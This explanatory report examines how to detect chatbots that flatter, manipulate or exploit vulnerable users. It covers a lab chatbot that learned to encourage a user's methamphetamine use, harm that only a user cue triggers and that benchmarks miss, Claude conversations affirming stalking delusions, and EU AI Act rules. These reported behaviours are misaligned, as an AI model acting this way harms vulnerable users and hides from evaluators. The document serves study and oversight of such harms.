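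Even with perfect definitions, a benchmark can miss a chatbot that targets particular users. Williams and colleagues gave their trained chatbots two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. They expected the tests to reveal the harmful behaviour, because it had spread from one kind of conversation to others. But the scores often didn't change, even for chatbots trained only on users who rewarded harm. When 2% of the therapy users rewarded harm, the scores matched those of the original model.

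The tests were a poor match for the behaviour. Toxicity tests measure abusive language, but the therapy chatbot was friendly when it encouraged a man to take methamphetamine. Sycophancy tests typically check whether a model changes its answer to suit a user's opinion, which is much milder than encouraging an addiction. Most importantly, the test prompts did not come from the kind of user the chatbot had learned to target. Williams and colleagues compare the learned behaviour to a backdoor, a hidden response that appears only after a particular trigger.

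Adding a few vulnerable users to a benchmark would not be enough to reveal that a chatbot exploits them. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 prompts contain the cue that triggers this behaviour, and the chatbot fails half of them. A score that would have been 90% falls to about 89%. Chance can move a score on 1,000 prompts by almost two points in either direction, so nobody would notice the drop. The designers would have to report the 20 prompts separately, which would require knowing the cue.

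A chatbot's training conversations contain whatever cue it learned to respond to, so the company that trained it can use another model to judge its replies to the same kinds of users. Outsiders can't run this check without those conversations. In the laboratory, the check caught blatant harm, such as support for drug use, but often missed subtler steering.

Asking a chatbot how it treats users is no substitute for checking its behaviour. When the researchers confronted the therapy chatbot about treating users differently, it tended either to end the conversation or to "admit" what it was doing. The admission was true, but a chatbot trained to please might also confess to something it had not done.

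A company can write a benchmark for a particular harm, as OpenAI did for emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that GPT-5's score rose from 0.507 for the August 2025 version to 0.976 for the October version. The test has more than 1,000 conversations chosen to be difficult, so these scores don't describe typical use.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) also reports that clinicians who reviewed 507 difficult conversations about emotional reliance judged that the new GPT-5 gave 42% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o. That is a real but less dramatic improvement. If the automated test were as strict as the clinicians, the new GPT-5's 2.4% failure rate on it would imply that GPT-4o had failed only about 4% of the time, which is hard to believe for conversations chosen to be difficult. The clinicians probably applied a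 higher standard or saw harder cases.

OpenAI also used the same written definitions of good and bad replies to train and evaluate the model. A high score therefore shows that the model learned OpenAI's definitions. It is weaker evidence that users are less dependent, because the score measures dependence only indirectly.

### What 1.5 million conversations with Claude show

Researchers can observe cues in real conversations instead of guessing them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

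The researchers looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning those that might lead users to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. A small model discarded irrelevant chats, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model graded this potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The larger model also graded signs of vulnerability, such as a crisis or isolation, and checked for evidence that harm had actually occurred.

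| What the software found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe vulnerability | About 1 in 300 |
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |

These shares are small, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The most common mechanism was flattery. In some of the worst chats, Claude agreed that ordinary events proved someone was stalking the user. In others, it wrote romantic messages that users apparently sent word for word.

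Some of those people later told Claude that they regretted it, saying that the message had not sounded like them or that they wished they had trusted their own intuition. This is unusually direct evidence that someone rejected the behaviour on reflection, which click counts cannot provide. But the software analysed each conversation separately, so it missed anyone who regretted a message without mentioning it in the same chat. Most people who had adopted a distorted belief still held it and expressed no regret. The researchers therefore treat their figures for actual harm as minimums.

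That holds only if the software rarely raised false alarms. Its grade was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A program that graded every chat "mild" would meet it except when the human chose "severe". False alarms also matter more when the thing being measured is rare. If the software wrongly graded one harmless chat in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076%. The first model also discarded about a tenth of the chats it should have kept, which would lower the figure.

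The more vulnerable the user seemed, the more often the conversation had disempowerment potential. Vulnerable users may have been discussing different topics, so this doesn't show that Claude treated them differently. About 8% of chats about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of chats about software.

Suppose Claude goes wrong in 8% of relationship chats and 1% of software chats, whoever the user is. If 80% of vulnerable people's chats are about relationships and the rest are about software, 6.6% of their chats go wrong. If the proportions are reversed for everyone else, 2.4% of their chats go wrong. The rate is nearly three times as high for vulnerable people, even though Claude treats both groups the same. Comparing people within the same topic would help separate the effect of topic from any difference in treatment, and a paired test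 would help more.

Sharma and colleagues also looked at a separate set of conversations that users had rated, and found that those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. A company that trained on these ratings alone might therefore reward the wrong behaviour. The researchers also used artificial prompts to test a preference model, which scores replies during training. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes gave a higher score to the reply with more disempowerment potential.

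These results show that an incentive existed, but not that it caused Claude's behaviour in December. Among the rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May, around the time new versions of Claude came out. But the people who send ratings may also have changed, or users may have begun to trust Claude with more personal matters, so the researchers do not attribute the increase to any version.

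Only Anthropic can read these logs, so outsiders can't check the totals. But the team published its grading instructions, which another company could apply to its own conversations.

### How many people are attached to ChatGPT?

In October 2025 OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users and 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of heightened attachment. Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% would be at least 1.2 million people.

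OpenAI warns that such estimates are fragile and compares them to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose its detector finds 90% of attached users and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. If the true rate were 0.05%, the detector would flag about 0.145% of users, nearly the reported figure. OpenAI does not give the detector's error rates, so it is hard to know how far the estimate might be off.

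Clinicians also disagree about individual replies. When they judged whether the same reply was desirable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. Two people guessing at random would agree half the time if each approved half the replies. A reported fall in bad replies therefore depends partly on which clinicians judged them.

The 0.15% figure is an estimate of the share of users who are attached to ChatGPT in a given week, and doesn't measure anything ChatGPT did to them. Someone may become attached to a chatbot that behaves impeccably. The estimate also can't be compared with Anthropic's "1 in 300", because that is the share of conversations that involve a severely vulnerable person.

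OpenAI estimates that, in ordinary use, an update to GPT-5 reduced replies that broke the company's rules on emotional reliance by about 80%. To find out whether the update also made people less reliant, OpenAI would have to follow users over time.

### Asking people later, with a control group

A company could give a random group of users the more cautious version of its chatbot for six months and leave the others with the usual one. Random assignment would remove most of the doubts about Claude's logs, because the two groups would start with a similar mix of topics and troubles. The company could then compare how much each group used the chatbot and ask users whether they wish they had used it less.

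Suppose 10% of all users would express regret anyway, and the usual version raises this to 40% among the 2% who are vulnerable. The overall rate then rises to 10.6%. By the standard formula, the company needs about 40,000 answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it can identify the vulnerable users beforehand and survey only them, it needs about 30 from each group.

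Large chatbot companies have enough users for either survey, but academic researchers generally don't. This is one reason studies with volunteers report averages and provide little information about the few people worst affected. In the four-week trial of ChatGPT, a group that made up 2% of users would include only about 20 participants.

In a regret survey, the users in Claude's logs who still held distorted beliefs would count as satisfied, and the survey could miss people who had quit. The company can reduce the first problem by asking people at the start what they want from the chatbot, such as help sleeping better or getting back in touch with a sister, and checking six months later whether it happened. It can reduce the second by counting the people in each group who don't reply, since a much higher count in one group is a warning sign.

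An experiment of this kind can also test the effect of optimisation. If the two versions differ only in whether the company trained on thumbs-up ratings, any lasting difference between the groups comes from that training. The company could also run the paired tests on both versions. If a cue made no difference before the training and a large one afterwards, that would be about the strongest evidence possible that the training caused the change.

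### A detector of distress is also a sales tool

Identifying vulnerable users beforehand cuts the survey from 40,000 people to 30. It would also make selling to them cheaper, because there would be fewer people to reach. Like a betting company's records, a classifier that recognises people in distress could be used either to help them, by showing a crisis line number, or to sell to them, by offering a subscription discount.

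Benchmarks have a similar problem. The designers of *DarkBench* warn that someone could use their prompts to train a model to manipulate people more.

Sharma and colleagues limited the risk by reporting only groups of similar conversations. Software wrote the summaries, using illustrative phrases instead of users' actual words. This protects individuals from exposure, but the summaries can still be commercially useful. A product manager who reads that many users panic about message limits learns when to offer them an upgrade.

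Protecting someone often requires more than a summary. OpenAI sends some sensitive conversations to a safer model, so its software has to label those conversations as they happen. The company could delete the label when the chat ends and never attach it to the account, which would leave the marketing team nothing to search. But it then couldn't notice that someone had become steadily more dependent over three months, because no single conversation would reveal that.

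A company that keeps such labels could at least store them where its sales and growth teams can't reach them, and log every use. Because the labels record the cue, an auditor wouldn't have to guess it, and could compare the offers and notifications that labelled users receive with those sent to unlabelled users with similar use. If the label exists only for protection, labelled users should get no more sales messages than the others, and perhaps fewer.

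### What Article 5 of the EU AI Act requires

European law judges such inferences mainly by how they are used. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* treat software that openly analyses customers' emotions to support them as lawful persuasion. They treat it as manipulation if the software does this secretly to charge customers more when they are most likely to buy. A bank may also use a customer's age or financial situation to protect vulnerable people, if it follows the other relevant laws.

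Two relevant bans in Article 5 of the EU AI Act have applied since 2 February 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes their goal as preserving people's ability to make autonomous decisions. Each ban has several conditions, and a regulator must establish that all of them are met.

| | Article 5(1)(a): manipulation | Article 5(1)(b): exploiting vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
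| Conduct | Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system | The same |
| Method | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Effect on behaviour | Aims to distort behaviour materially, or does so, by appreciably impairing informed choice | Aims to distort behaviour materially, or does so |
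| Harm | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | The same |

The regulator must also show a plausible causal link between the method, the behaviour and the harm. It can act before the harm occurs, which helps with dependence that develops slowly.

It also does not have to prove that anybody intended the manipulation. The European Commission explains that "purposefully" covers a system that learned manipulative techniques from its training data, or because people rated them highly. The laboratory therapy chatbot closely fits this description. If a company supplied it in Europe without safeguards, the chatbot's encouragement to take drugs would very likely meet the conditions of the first ban.

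Regulators normally consider the average member of the group a system affects, much as in consumer law. But where manipulation is tailored to individuals, the guidelines allow them to consider its effect on specific people, so behaving well with 98% of its users would not exempt a chatbot.

The second ban covers grief and addiction poorly. The Commission excludes "grievances or loneliness" because anyone may experience them, and the same reasoning would exclude ordinary grief. The Commission adds that exploiting such states may still fall under the first ban. The table applies the Commission's definitions to people like those in the earlier cases.

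| Person | A vulnerability listed in Article 5(1)(b)? |
|---|---|
| A child attached to a chatbot | Yes, because of age |
| A lonely adult | No |
| A recently bereaved adult | Not because of grief alone |
| An adult with a lasting gambling disorder | Possibly, as a disability |
| A gambler deep in debt | Possibly, because of the debt |

The last two entries are uncertain. Disability includes long-term mental impairments that hinder a person's participation in society, so a severe addiction or prolonged grief disorder might qualify, but the Commission does not give either as an example. It does mention over-indebtedness as a situation that may count. A compulsive gambler could therefore have a stronger claim once he is over-indebted than before, but only if the system exploited a weakness that came from the debt.

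The first ban has no list of protected groups, so it is more likely to cover mourners and people with addictions. One of the Commission's examples is a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent, encourages addiction-like behaviour and may lead to suicide. A companion that only becomes more appealing and keeps people engaged is lawful if it is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence.

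Significant harm will probably be the hardest condition to prove. Keeping someone on a companion app for another 98 seconds doesn't meet it, and neither does selling a pair of boots with a false stock notice. The number of people affected is relevant, but the effect on each must still be material. Consumer law has no such threshold, so it is better suited to small losses spread over many shoppers. The Commission also wants regulators to interpret the bans narrowly because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

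These interpretations may change. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

Article 5 requires less evidence than a researcher would of how the behaviour arose, so a regulator can succeed without tracing it to a reward or an A/B test. However, the guidelines accept as a defence that the manipulation was "merely incidental" and that the company had taken suitable precautions. The dispute is then about what the company could reasonably have foreseen and what it did about it. Results from paired tests before release would be good evidence of precaution if the company acted on them, but strong evidence against it if it saw the failures and released the product anyway.
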